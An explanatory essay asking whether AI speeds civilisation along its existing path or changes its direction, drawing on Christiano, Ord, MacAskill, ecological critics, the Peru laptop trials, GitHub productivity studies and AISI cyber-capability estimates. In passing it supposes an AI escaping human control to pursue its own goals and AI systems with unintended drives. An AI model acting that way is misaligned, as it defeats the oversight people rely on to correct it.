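# Does faster technological progress matter if civilisation is heading in a bad direction?

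## What pace, direction and a negative direction mean

Some people think that civilisation is heading somewhere bad. They may have in mind a damaged climate, industrial animal farming, a war that ends humanity, or a comfortable future that wastes most of what people could have achieved. If they also see artificial intelligence (AI) speeding up research and business, they may well ask whether reaching a bad outcome sooner makes any difference.

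The question belongs to ethics and to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices shape the long-run course of civilisation. One common answer starts from the claim that general computing and AI change the pace of civilisation but not its direction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar claim about progress in general in *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013). To judge such claims, we first need to settle what "pace" and "direction" mean, and what makes a direction bad.

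### Pace, direction and trajectory

A civilisation's pace is how soon a given sequence of developments happens, and its direction is which sequence happens and where it leads, whatever the dates. Suppose two drivers travel the same 300-kilometre road, one at 60 kilometres an hour and the other at 100. The first takes five hours and the second takes three, but they pass the same towns in the same order and stop at the same place, so their journeys differ only in pace. A driver who turns off towards the coast has changed direction, even if her journey takes just as long as it would have on the original road.

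In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) distinguished pace from direction with two historical examples. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his work moved the world faster along its existing path. The men who deliberated over the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to amend, so their work changed the path. The two cases differ in whether the same thing would have happened anyway. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a change of direction also have extremely long-lasting effects and matter morally.

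In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes an approach that treats the state of civilisation at any moment as a point in a space, with dimensions such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom. History traces a path through that space. The direction is the path itself and the pace is the speed along it, so two histories could follow the same path at different speeds, or spend longer at different points on it.

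A trajectory, in the sense that Ord goes on to use, is the curve of how good or bad the world is at each moment. Time runs along the horizontal axis and value up the vertical one. The height of the curve depends on one's theory of value: for a classical utilitarian it is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering, while other theories might also count knowledge, art or equality. The area under the curve is the value of the future:

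V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 (now) to t = τ (the end of humanity)

Here v(t) is the value of the world at time t. When the bad outweighs the good, v(t) is negative, and the area between the curve and zero is subtracted from the future's total value. For example, a future of 500 years at 10 units a year followed by 100 years at −20 units a year has a total value of 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units.

The method works only if value is at least roughly quantitative and it makes sense to assign it to particular times and add it up. Ord notes that this rules out some theories, such as one based on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. He also doesn't discount benefits merely because they come later.

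A change of pace alters the trajectory even when the direction stays the same, because the world reaches each height on the curve at a different date. Beckstead's terms can cause confusion, because he uses "trajectory" for a whole collection of graphs (wealth, technology, happiness and so on) and "trajectory change" only for what this report calls a change of direction.

Most of the area may be in the far future. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, addresses how much this should guide people now. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a demanding version, in which anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should focus mainly on improving the very long-run future.

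### Advancements and speed-ups

"Moving faster" can mean two things. One is an advancement, which Ord describes in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). In Ord's example, a burst of faster progress puts science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms all one year ahead of where they would have been, and they stay a year ahead after the burst ends. Similarly, a driver who speeds up for one stretch and then returns to her old speed reaches every later town ten minutes earlier.

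A speed-up is a lasting increase in the rate at which developments follow one another. Ord gives the example of a society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. This driver has a better engine, and her lead grows with every kilometre. In symbols, an advancement of size δ replaces the curve v(t) with v(t + δ), which slides it to the left. A speed-up by a factor γ replaces it with v(γt), which squeezes it. The difference is invisible at first and large later on:

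| Year in which a milestone was due | Year after a one-year advancement | Year with a 1 per cent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,010 | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| 10,100 | 10,099 | 10,000 |

Development ran faster after the agricultural and industrial revolutions than before them, so both look like speed-ups. But Ord argues that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, causing it now only brings its date forward, and the result is an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether an industrial revolution would have happened eventually if the actual one had not.

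Suppose that an invention doubles the rate of development, and that one laboratory delivers it in 2040 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2050. Between 2040 and 2050, civilisation develops as much as it would have in twenty years at the old rate, instead of ten. After 2050, the rate is the same as it would have been without the laboratory's work, so the lead stays at ten years of development at the old rate, or five years at the new one. The laboratory's contribution is therefore a five-year advancement, even though the invention doubles the rate of development permanently.

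Both ideas are simplifications, because they assume that everything moves together. Real inventions advance some fields more than others, and Ord treats a deliberate effort to do this as a change in where civilisation is going. The word "progress" can also mislead. *Speeding up development*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that talking about speeding up "progress" may imply that the developments are good and worth having sooner, which a person who thinks the path is bad would deny.

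### Four meanings of a negative direction

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy and AI, compares the world to a ship. Some people try to help by rowing, to reach the current destination faster, and others by steering towards a better one. Karnofsky thinks much of their disagreement comes from different views of where the world is heading by default. People who call the default direction bad may mean at least four different things.

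**Conditions are getting worse.** The curve slopes downward, as in a fishing region where each decade brings warmer water and fewer species, so that children inherit less than their parents did. Ecological critics of industrial society often see the whole world this way. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, some written with Fin Moorhouse, lists environmentalism among the outlooks from which the present world is a moral catastrophe, on the grounds that people are causing climate change, destroying ecosystems and wiping out species. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such an outlook need not hold that the world has got worse, so an ecological critic who speaks of a bad direction is also claiming that the damage is mounting. The same list includes religious and conservative outlooks, whose holders lament the erosion of spiritual values and falling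 marriage and birth rates.

**The future holds more bad than good in total.** The area under the curve is negative, whichever way it slopes. An example is a civilisation that spreads to other planets and takes factory farming with it for a million years. Such futures are a central worry of suffering-focused ethicists, who prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. They call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks". Moorhouse and MacAskill do not write from that position, but they say that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They specify that they mean the present balance, not the value of the whole future. The distinction matters because people might give up factory farming next century.

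Whether a total is negative also depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. A year with 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering has a balance of +8 if the two count equally, +2 if suffering counts four times as much, and −10 if it counts ten times as much. MacAskill tentatively places his own estimate between four and ten, a range wide enough that two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it was worth having.

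**Civilisation is heading for collapse or extinction.** The curve may be high and rising, but it falls away or stops early. Nuclear war is the familiar example, and engineered pandemics are a newer one. Writers on extinction risk generally use the wider idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined to cover both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A collapse with no recovery would count. Beckstead reported in 2013 that some people who had studied these threats put the chance of such a catastrophe within a century above 10 per cent, though he warned that such expert estimates are subjective and suffer from selection bias. Derek Parfit, whose argument Beckstead retells, thought the worst part of extinction in a nuclear war would be the loss of all the lives and achievements that could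 have followed, rather than the deaths of everyone then alive. AI is now a prominent part of this worry. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes the key claim of the case against faster AI development to be that AI has a unique connection to possible human extinction, which housing policy, medicine and even war lack.

**The future is good but falls far short of what was possible.** In this case the curve stays above zero and may last as long as anyone could want, but a far higher curve was possible. MacAskill is the main recent writer on this kind of missed potential. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible futures. He and Moorhouse define a "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

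Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are alive at any time and free to live as they like, war has ended, and nature has been restored. Most people would be delighted with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still miss most of the available value, for instance because it stayed in one solar system when it could have settled a galaxy, or because its members owned digital minds that deserved better. Comparisons like "a tenth as good" need a scale, which they define using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the first or near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the second. Some readers will refuse that gamble when the certain option is the common-sense utopia, which gives them a reason to doubt that it falls so far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that their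 view is not intuitively obvious.

### How the four come apart

A single path can be negative in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose, for the sake of simple numbers, that humanity could last 1,000 years at most and that the best achievable future would be worth 200,000 units. Value changes at a steady rate in each of these invented futures:

| Future | Value per year | Length | Total value |
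|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | falls from 10 to 6 | 1,000 years | 8,000 |
| Easing misery | rises from −10 to −2 | 1,000 years | −6,000 |
| Short bloom | rises from 10 to 20 | 100 years | 1,500 |
| Pleasant plateau | stays at 11 | 1,000 years | 11,000 |

The short bloom is good now and gets better every year until it ends. A historian in its ninetieth year would have excellent evidence that conditions were improving, but the writer on extinction risk would still be right about where it was heading. In the slow decline, every generation is worse off than the last, yet its total is more than five times that of the short bloom. Conditions improve throughout the easing misery, but it is the only one of the four with more bad than good. People in the pleasant plateau have no reason to complain of decline, suffering or an early end, but it still achieves less than 6 per cent of what was possible.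 The slow decline and the short bloom also fail by that standard.

The effects of a change of pace may differ in each case. An ecological critic needs to know whether faster progress only brings the damage sooner or also adds to it. Someone who fears a future with more suffering than happiness needs to know whether a faster pace changes the amount of suffering or only when it happens. Someone who expects extinction has to ask whether it would also come sooner. For a writer on missed potential, much depends on whether people in a hurry would settle for a different future from the one they would have chosen with more time.

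## The argument that computing and AI change only the pace

Someone who fears one of these futures might expect AI to change it, for better or worse. The claim that computing and AI change only the pace of civilisation, or the pace-only claim for short, implies that it won't. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing and AI help with almost every human activity.
2. They speed up each activity in roughly the same proportion.
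3. What happens next depends on how far those activities have got, and not on the date.
4. Therefore, the same events happen in the same order, only sooner.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risks, and Nate Hagens discuss what makes AI so general. Schmachtenberger points out that computing can improve bioengineering, drones, nuclear weapons, marketing and even the chips it runs on, whereas a nuclear weapon does not make its owner better at bioengineering.

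But a tool that speeds up every project can still change the order in which they finish, if it speeds up some more than others. Suppose that, without AI, researchers would finish a vaccine in eight years and someone could build the virus it protects against in ten. If AI doubles the speed of both projects, the vaccine arrives after four years and the virus after five. If AI doubles the speed of vaccine research but quadruples the speed of virus design, the virus arrives after two and a half years, a year and a half before the vaccine.

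A little mathematics shows exactly what the argument needs. Let x(t) list how far each activity has got at time t, and suppose that the rate at which each one advances depends only on where things stand:

dx/dt = f(x)

If AI multiplies every rate by the same number γ, the equation becomes dx/dt = γf(x), and the new history is x(γt), which follows the same path γ times as fast. This result generally fails if AI multiplies different rates by different numbers. It also fails if f depends on the date as well as on x, as it would if some important events happened at times that AI didn't affect.

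The pace-only claim does not by itself show whether moving faster matters. Some people who accept it conclude that pace hardly matters, but they must also assume that the dates of events have little effect on the value of the future, perhaps because nearly all of that value lies in a long final period that will be much the same whenever it begins. Others, who conclude that moving faster makes things worse, must assume that people lose something when bad events come sooner.

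Suppose a town will flood in 30 years, and faster development brings the flood forward to year 20. The difference may be trivial to someone concerned with the next 10,000 years. But a resident loses ten dry years, and an engineer who needed 25 years to build a flood wall can no longer finish it in time. All three could agree about what happens and in what order.

### Christiano: problems and solutions arrive together

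Christiano thinks that the pace of progress hardly matters in the very long run, except to people who are in a hurry. When he explained his reasons more fully in 2014, he began with the familiar argument that technology, wealth and social reform have made life much better so far, so more of them should make it better still. He accepts this for people alive in the next 100 years, and perhaps the next 500. He even thinks society underestimates how much those generations stand to gain, which is one reason he finds his own position painful to defend.

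Christiano disagrees about the effect on people who come later. Better technology improves life now and helps people develop still better technology, which is enough to explain why progress and quality of life have risen together. But he expects progress to slow almost to nothing long before humanity ends. People who live after that point will enjoy about the same conditions whether their ancestors took 1,000 years to get there or 1,100.

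Christiano disputes the idea that advancing quickly is safer because an advanced society copes better with danger. Faster progress does improve people's ability to cope with problems, he argues, but it brings the problems forward at almost the same rate, because almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs are of our own making. Better biology, for example, gives people both new medicines and new ways to engineer a pandemic, and getting it ten years sooner would bring both forward by ten years.

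He illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which someone magically replaces the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living in the calendar years from 1800 to 1900 would have a much better time. In the long run, though, the same things would happen, just 100 years sooner. The First World War would begin in 1814 and the first moon landing would happen in 1869.

Faster progress would not change the timing of some events. If technology had been a century ahead, the great solar storm of 1859, which disrupted telegraph lines around the world, would have struck a civilisation with the power grids and early satellites of 1959. One of Christiano's critics raised the same objection about asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with intelligent aliens. Christiano put the combined chance of such events at less than 0.01 per cent a year, and the critic replied that even this rate adds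 up to about 10 per cent over 1,000 years. That is a fair estimate of the total danger, but bringing safety forward by one year removes only one year of it, or a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

Another objection is that fast progress makes a society more functional, so that it handles each new problem better. Christiano thinks this is possible but speculative. Testing it would require separating the effects of being rich from the effects of getting rich quickly, since a society that grows slowly can eventually reach the same level of wealth. He also sees no sign that progress was about to stall over the last thousand years, which makes it harder to argue that civilisation needs fast progress to keep advancing.

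His arguments are a reasonable defence of the view that a pure change of pace has little effect on the far future, but they do not establish that AI changes only the pace. The magic that replaces 1800 with 1900 moves medicine, weapons, laws and moral beliefs forward together, whereas a new invention does not bring the laws of a later century with it. Christiano does not claim otherwise, and he thinks that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others matters about ten times as much as advancing progress as a whole. He wrote that faster AI development would be a huge benefit to the present generation, but that understanding where AI was going was probably more important.

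### Heinberg, Schmachtenberger and Hagens: AI as an accelerator

A group of writers on energy and ecology also see AI as an accelerator, but they conclude that moving faster makes things worse. Richard Heinberg argued in a 2023 article for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that AI is likely to accelerate everything people are already doing. He compares it with four earlier accelerators:

- Money, which appeared about 5,000 years ago, allowed trade to expand.
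- Metal weapons made wars deadlier.
- Writing, printing and later media gave some people more influence over the minds of others.
- Fossil fuels sped up mining, manufacturing, farming and transport.

Heinberg considers fossil fuels the most powerful of the four. In two centuries, he says, energy use per person and the population have each grown eightfold, so total energy use has grown about 64-fold. He believes the human enterprise is already too large and turns nature into waste and pollution too quickly to sustain itself. If humanity is heading for disaster, AI could bring it on much sooner and leave less time to avoid it.

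However, his history does not fit the pace-only claim very well. By his own account, metal weapons allowed kingdoms and empires to take over societies that lacked them. Conquest gave those societies different futures, rather than just bringing their own futures sooner. At least some of the earlier accelerators therefore changed civilisation's direction as well as its pace, so we can't assume that AI will change only the pace just because it belongs on the same list.

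#### Cheaper energy and the Jevons paradox

Heinberg argues that AI could increase the use of resources, for example by making energy production more efficient. Energy would then become cheaper, and people would find new uses for it and end up using more. He calls this the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it.

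The classic form of the paradox concerns efficiency in using fuel. Suppose that a haulage firm burns 100 litres of diesel to drive 1,000 kilometres, and then buys engines that go twice as far on each litre. Driving is now cheaper, so the firm may take on more work:

| Distance driven with the new engines | Diesel burned |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 50 litres |
| 1,500 km | 75 litres |
| 2,000 km | 100 litres |
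| 2,500 km | 125 litres |

If the firm drives 1,500 kilometres, it loses half of the possible saving but still burns less diesel than before. The paradox occurs only if it drives more than 2,000. In general, if a 1 per cent fall in the cost of driving raises the distance driven by η per cent, fuel use is proportional to e^(η−1), where e is the efficiency of the engines, so greater efficiency raises fuel use only when η is above 1.

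Heinberg's example differs slightly because in it AI makes energy itself cheaper. People usually buy at least a little more of something when its price falls, so energy use would probably rise. Whether the damage would also rise depends on which kind of energy becomes cheaper. If AI makes solar power cheaper than coal, people could use more energy and still burn less coal. That would be a change of direction, and a good one from Heinberg's point of view.

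Schmachtenberger gives a similar example from mining. Many deposits are not quite worth digging up at current prices. If AI lowers the cost of extraction, companies will mine them, which adds to both economic growth and environmental damage. Hagens, who compares AI to the turbo button in a video game, thinks effects like this matter more than the electricity and water AI itself uses.

#### Why faster could mean worse

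Hagens describes the global economy as a "superorganism" whose overall direction nobody decides. Families, companies and states organise themselves around profit, which leads to growth, and growth requires energy, materials and technology. In this picture, AI increases the economy's demand for energy and materials but leaves it organised around profit.

Schmachtenberger likewise says that AI accelerates every part of the "metacrisis", his term for the linked dangers of ecological damage, war and new technology. But he adds that an AI that escaped human control and pursued its own goals would also be a danger in its own right. He attributes AI's accelerating effect to the goals and institutions people have now, and says they would use AI for different things if those were different.

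AI can help people catch fish faster, but it does not make the fish breed faster. The ecological argument also depends on this fact, which the simple version of the pace-only claim leaves out. Suppose a lake has 1,000 tonnes of fish and gains 100 tonnes a year, and a fleet catches 120 tonnes a year. The stock falls by 20 tonnes a year and lasts for 50 years, during which the fleet catches 6,000 tonnes. If AI doubles the annual catch to 240 tonnes, the stock falls by 140 tonnes a year and lasts for only about seven years, during which the fleet catches about 1,700 tonnes.

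So doubling the speed of fishing makes the collapse come seven times sooner, and people eat far less fish in total. If the fleet had instead been catching 80 tonnes a year, which the lake could support indefinitely, doubling the catch to 160 tonnes would cause a collapse that would never have happened otherwise. It is unrealistic to treat the lake's yearly gain as constant, as these numbers do, but it's still true that when human activity speeds up and nature doesn't, the relation between them changes. The ecological writers have good reason to say that acceleration could make things worse, but partly because it does more than bring the same events forward.

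#### Hagens's reply to Amodei

Hagens restated the argument in 2026, in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. He also described humanity as passing through a dangerous technological adolescence, which it could survive with careful governance. Hagens praised Amodei for discussing the risks openly, but thought he said almost nothing about energy, water, materials or ecological limits.

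Hagens mainly questions what all this intelligence is for. If progress continues to mean more production, consumption and extraction, he argues, AI will provide a more direct and efficient path "to the same cliff". He also doubts that the adulthood Amodei imagines is possible, which he says would involve economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. An economy growing at 10 per cent doubles in just over seven years and is about 17 times its original size after 30 years, while one growing at 20 per cent doubles in just under four years and is more than 230 times its original size after 30.

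These figures don't show that such growth is impossible, because economic output differs from physical throughput. Whether it is possible depends on how much energy and material each unit of output needs, and Hagens poses it as a question. He also doesn't think the direction is beyond anyone's control. He calls for courts, regulators and international treaties to govern AI, which would make little sense if the cliff were unavoidable. He argues that AI won't change the direction by itself while people's goals and institutions stay as they are.

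### Technology as an amplifier

Anyone who claims that computing and AI change only the pace needs to explain why such powerful tools would leave people's goals unchanged. The best candidate explanation is amplification. Hagens cites a remark by Dennis Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, that new tools don't change goals but only amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama has defended a broader thesis, that technology amplifies the intentions and capacities people already have.

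We can think of technology as a multiplier. If a tool multiplies results by five, it turns 4 into 20, 0 into 0 and −2 into −10. A records system helps a good clinic treat more patients, does nothing for a clinic with no staff, and helps a brutal police force find more dissidents. On this view, a civilisation with bad priorities would use AI to pursue them more effectively.

Amplification differs from a change of pace, though. Suppose a kingdom has a strength of 10, its neighbour has 2, and a new tool multiplies both by ten. The kingdom's lead grows from 8 to 80, and its ruler may now attempt a conquest he would never have risked before. History may take a different course even though the tool amplified both sides equally and neither changed its intentions.

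Tools can also change the people who use them. Heinberg asks how many phone numbers people now know by heart, and how many people could find their way around a strange city without a map app. Schmachtenberger argues that technology is not neutral between values, because a new tool leads people to behave differently and the new behaviour affects how they think. Hagens argues that AI systems may have drives that nobody intended, because developers grow them through training instead of designing them part by part. Such a system could pursue goals that no human ever held.

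### The laptop trials in Peru

Researchers can test the amplification thesis on a small scale by giving a general tool to some people and not to others. One Laptop per Child aimed to provide cheap, durable laptops to children in poor regions. Peru received about 902,000 of them, more than any other country. If technology mainly amplifies existing capacities, laptops should do little for learning in schools where teachers lack the skills or support to use them.

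Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, in *Technology and child development*, reported a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools. After 15 months, the programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but they did no better in maths or language. An earlier version of the paper, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), also found no effect on enrolment, but some improvement in general cognitive skills.

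Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, therefore studied a different group of schools over about ten years. They started with 956 public primary schools in Peru's poorest districts. A random draw had assigned 567 of these to the laptop programme and 389 to a control group. The researchers excluded 105 schools with only one teacher, because the government decided to give laptops to all of those, and 320 schools chosen for the shorter trial, whose control schools were due to join the programme after the trial ended. That left 531 schools, 296 in the programme and 235 controls.

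The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet access. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed national exam results and the progress of individual pupils through 2019. In the final version of *Laptops in the Long Run*, they found no significant effect on academic performance, on whether pupils completed primary or secondary school, or on whether they enrolled at university. They found some evidence that slightly fewer pupils moved up to the next grade each year.

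This result was fairly precise. In their summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) say they can rule out gains in second-grade exam scores of more than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Some control schools received laptops from 2011, which could have hidden part of the effect. But the results were similar for older pupils and earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

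A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools suggests why so little changed. Teachers in the programme were 35 percentage points more likely to report training on the laptops, but their digital skills were no better, and computer use in lessons rose only slightly. Cueto and colleagues found that pupils became much more skilled with the laptops themselves, by 0.40 standard deviations. They became no better at using the internet and did no better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency.

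These results fit Toyama's thesis quite well, because the laptops gave schools a new capability that most teachers could not make much use of. The results fit the idea of a uniform speed-up much less well. Pupils with laptops did not reach the same level of maths or reading sooner than other pupils. They became much better at using one device while their schoolwork hardly changed, so even this general tool did not improve every activity by the same proportion.

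The trial is also only a partial test of amplification. A stricter test would give laptops to both well-run and badly run schools and check whether the well-run ones gained more. Cueto and colleagues point to some evidence of this kind, noting that successful uses of technology in developing countries often combine it with extra teaching time and guided learning. Other studies they cite found mixed effects. Lakdawala and co-authors found that Peruvian schools with a new internet connection gained 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year, and 0.06 to 0.11 after five. Yanguas studied Uruguay's laptop programme and found no effect on how many students finished high school or went on to further study, but some evidence that university students moved from science and technology to the social sciences.

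A trial of school laptops provides little evidence about civilisation as a whole. Researchers compared Peruvian schools with more laptops to schools with fewer over the same period. If computing was changing the country's politics, economy or culture, both groups were affected, and the comparison would miss it. The trial also provides no evidence about how rival companies or armies would use a new technology. An offline laptop with some e-books does nothing until a child opens it, whereas an AI system can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

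### Whether technology has a fixed course

Amplification might explain why people's goals stay the same, but not why later developments should come in the same order. To explain the order, a defender of the pace-only claim can appeal to technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course that people can do little to change and society has to adapt to. The independent origins of farming offer some support for this view.

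Another argument is that competition can spread a technology whether or not it makes life better. Schmachtenberger illustrates this with a story about the plough, which he admits did not happen in exactly this way anywhere. Some peoples revere the buffalo and refuse to whip an animal all day to make it pull a plough. Their neighbours do use ploughs, so they grow more food, have more children and survive more hard winters. Eventually the peoples who refused lose out, and the plough spreads. He thinks that AI companies face similar pressure, because the developers who worry least about risk get to market first and gain money and influence.

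Hagens suggests that governments may have no real choice either. He says they have taken on debts they cannot repay without a burst of growth, and they see AI as the last thing that might provide it. The United States also fears falling behind China. He describes this as partly speculation. If it is correct, one country holding back would mostly affect who develops AI and when.

But people sometimes escape such races. Schmachtenberger's own examples are laws that prevent companies from cutting down national forests, and the nuclear standoff in which each side accepted that striking first would destroy both. He thinks international agreements on AI would be much harder to keep, because there is no world government to enforce them and each side would suspect the other of cheating. That is a reason to expect failure in many cases, but it doesn't prove the outcome is fixed.

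Determinism also gives the pace-only claim less support than it may seem to. In Schmachtenberger's story, the plough was bound to spread, so inventing it a year earlier would have changed only the dates, but the plough itself still determined which peoples survived and how they treated animals. Similarly, if AI is inevitable, a company that builds it sooner may only make it arrive earlier, but AI itself could still change civilisation's direction as well as its pace.

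## How a general technology can also change direction

Even if AI is bound to arrive, its effect on civilisation's direction depends on how much it speeds up each activity that shapes the future. The claim that AI changes only the pace holds if it gives the same proportional speed-up to every kind of progress that shapes the future, including progress in law, diplomacy and moral thinking as well as science and engineering.

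### The equal-multiplier condition

Different kinds of progress need not be equally fast to satisfy this condition. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Harmful capability, such as the ability to make dangerous viruses, grows at 10 per cent a year. Protective capability, such as the ability to make vaccines, grows at 8 per cent. Both start at 1 and grow continuously:

H(t) = e^(0.10t) and P(t) = e^(0.08t)

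Harm reaches 2 after about seven years, when protection stands at 1.74. The table shows how AI could alter this:

| Effect of AI | Growth of harm | Growth of protection | Years until harm reaches 2 | Protection at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 6.9 | 1.74 |
| Doubles both rates | 20% | 16% | 3.5 | 1.74 |
| Triples harm, doubles protection | 30% | 16% | 2.3 | 1.45 |
| Doubles harm, triples protection | 20% | 24% | 3.5 | 2.30 |

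When AI doubles the rates of both harmful and protective progress, civilisation faces the same danger with the same protection, only sooner. If AI speeds up harmful progress more, civilisation has less protection when it meets that danger than it would have had without AI. In the last row, the uneven effect is an improvement because AI speeds up protective progress more.

If harm (H) grows at rate a and protection (P) at rate b, then P = H^(b/a). Multiplying both rates by the same number leaves b/a unchanged, but multiplying them by different numbers changes it. The shared multiplier can vary over time, so AI could double both rates in one decade and quadruple them in the next without changing how much protection there is at each level of harm.

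An equal boost from AI leaves direction unchanged only if it multiplies the growth rates of both capabilities, rather than the capabilities themselves. If AI doubled both capabilities overnight and left their growth rates alone, protection would be at 2 instead of 1.74 when harm reached 2.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives an example similar to the kingdom whose lead over its neighbour grew when both became ten times as strong. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, he imagines that work on disaster shelters depends on the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. With ten supporters and one opponent, the difference is 9. If education multiplies both groups by 100, the ratio stays the same but the difference grows to 900. Tomasik thinks people like him would probably oppose the shelters, because he expects shelters to make space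 colonisation more likely without making people's values more humane. So education would leave him worse off, even though it strengthened both sides by the same factor.

### Differential progress

In a 2002 paper quoted at length in the Strata of the World blog essay *Technological progress* (2021), Bostrom took the view that developments are neutral for security if they advance offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its enemies. He therefore recommended trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that would mean advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

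This is an example of differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. It changes the direction of progress rather than its pace, because it changes the order in which dangers and protections arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI, proposing that research on making AI safe should outpace research on making it more capable. Tomasik extended it to philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation.

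He asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building general AI. He thinks their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but less than they actually did over the following centuries. The builders would have made worse decisions than people would make today.

Like Christiano, Tomasik separates the effects of being rich from those of getting rich quickly. He asks whether the world would be more reflective *at a given level of technology* if it had grown faster, which is like asking how much protection exists when harm reaches 2. He finds the answer unclear, because slower growth may give people more time to adapt, but faster growth may promote trade and democracy and reduce the risk of war. He also quotes an online commenter who says that a cold war between China and the United States could slow the economy while speeding up military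 research, which would change the mix of progress as well as its pace.

### Writing software and shipping it

Software provides some of the best evidence on whether AI speeds everything up equally, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people would have been using such tools privately. They then compared the two over 30 weeks.

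The table shows the average increases in weeks 21 to 30. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
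| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which carry out tasks without supervision, brought the total increase in commits to about 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review, combine and release the code. Similarly, a restaurant with only one oven will not serve ten times as many meals if its cook learns to chop vegetables ten times as fast.

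The gap was even wider once the software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not had time to find them.

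The study was not an experiment, and developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted either of two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers adopted one tool, but rose by 23 per cent after they adopted the other. Even if busy periods explain a rise of that size, it is too small to account for most of the effect of AI agents.

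These results show that AI speeds up some stages of software production more than others. That alone doesn't show a change of direction, since the same software could come out in the same order but sooner. The direction would change if some people depended more than others on the stages that AI speeds up less. A criminal may need only one program that works once, whereas a hospital has to test a repair and install it on every machine. Demirer and colleagues did not study this possibility, but it is a reason to look at computer security separately.

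AI may also help some programmers more than others, though studies differ on which. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, looked for AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI in 37 per cent of their code and experienced programmers in 27 per cent, but only the experienced group became more productive. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. Both findings may be right, because an experienced programmer can be inactive on GitHub and the studies cover different periods and tools.

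### Attack and defence in computer security

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI systems by the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

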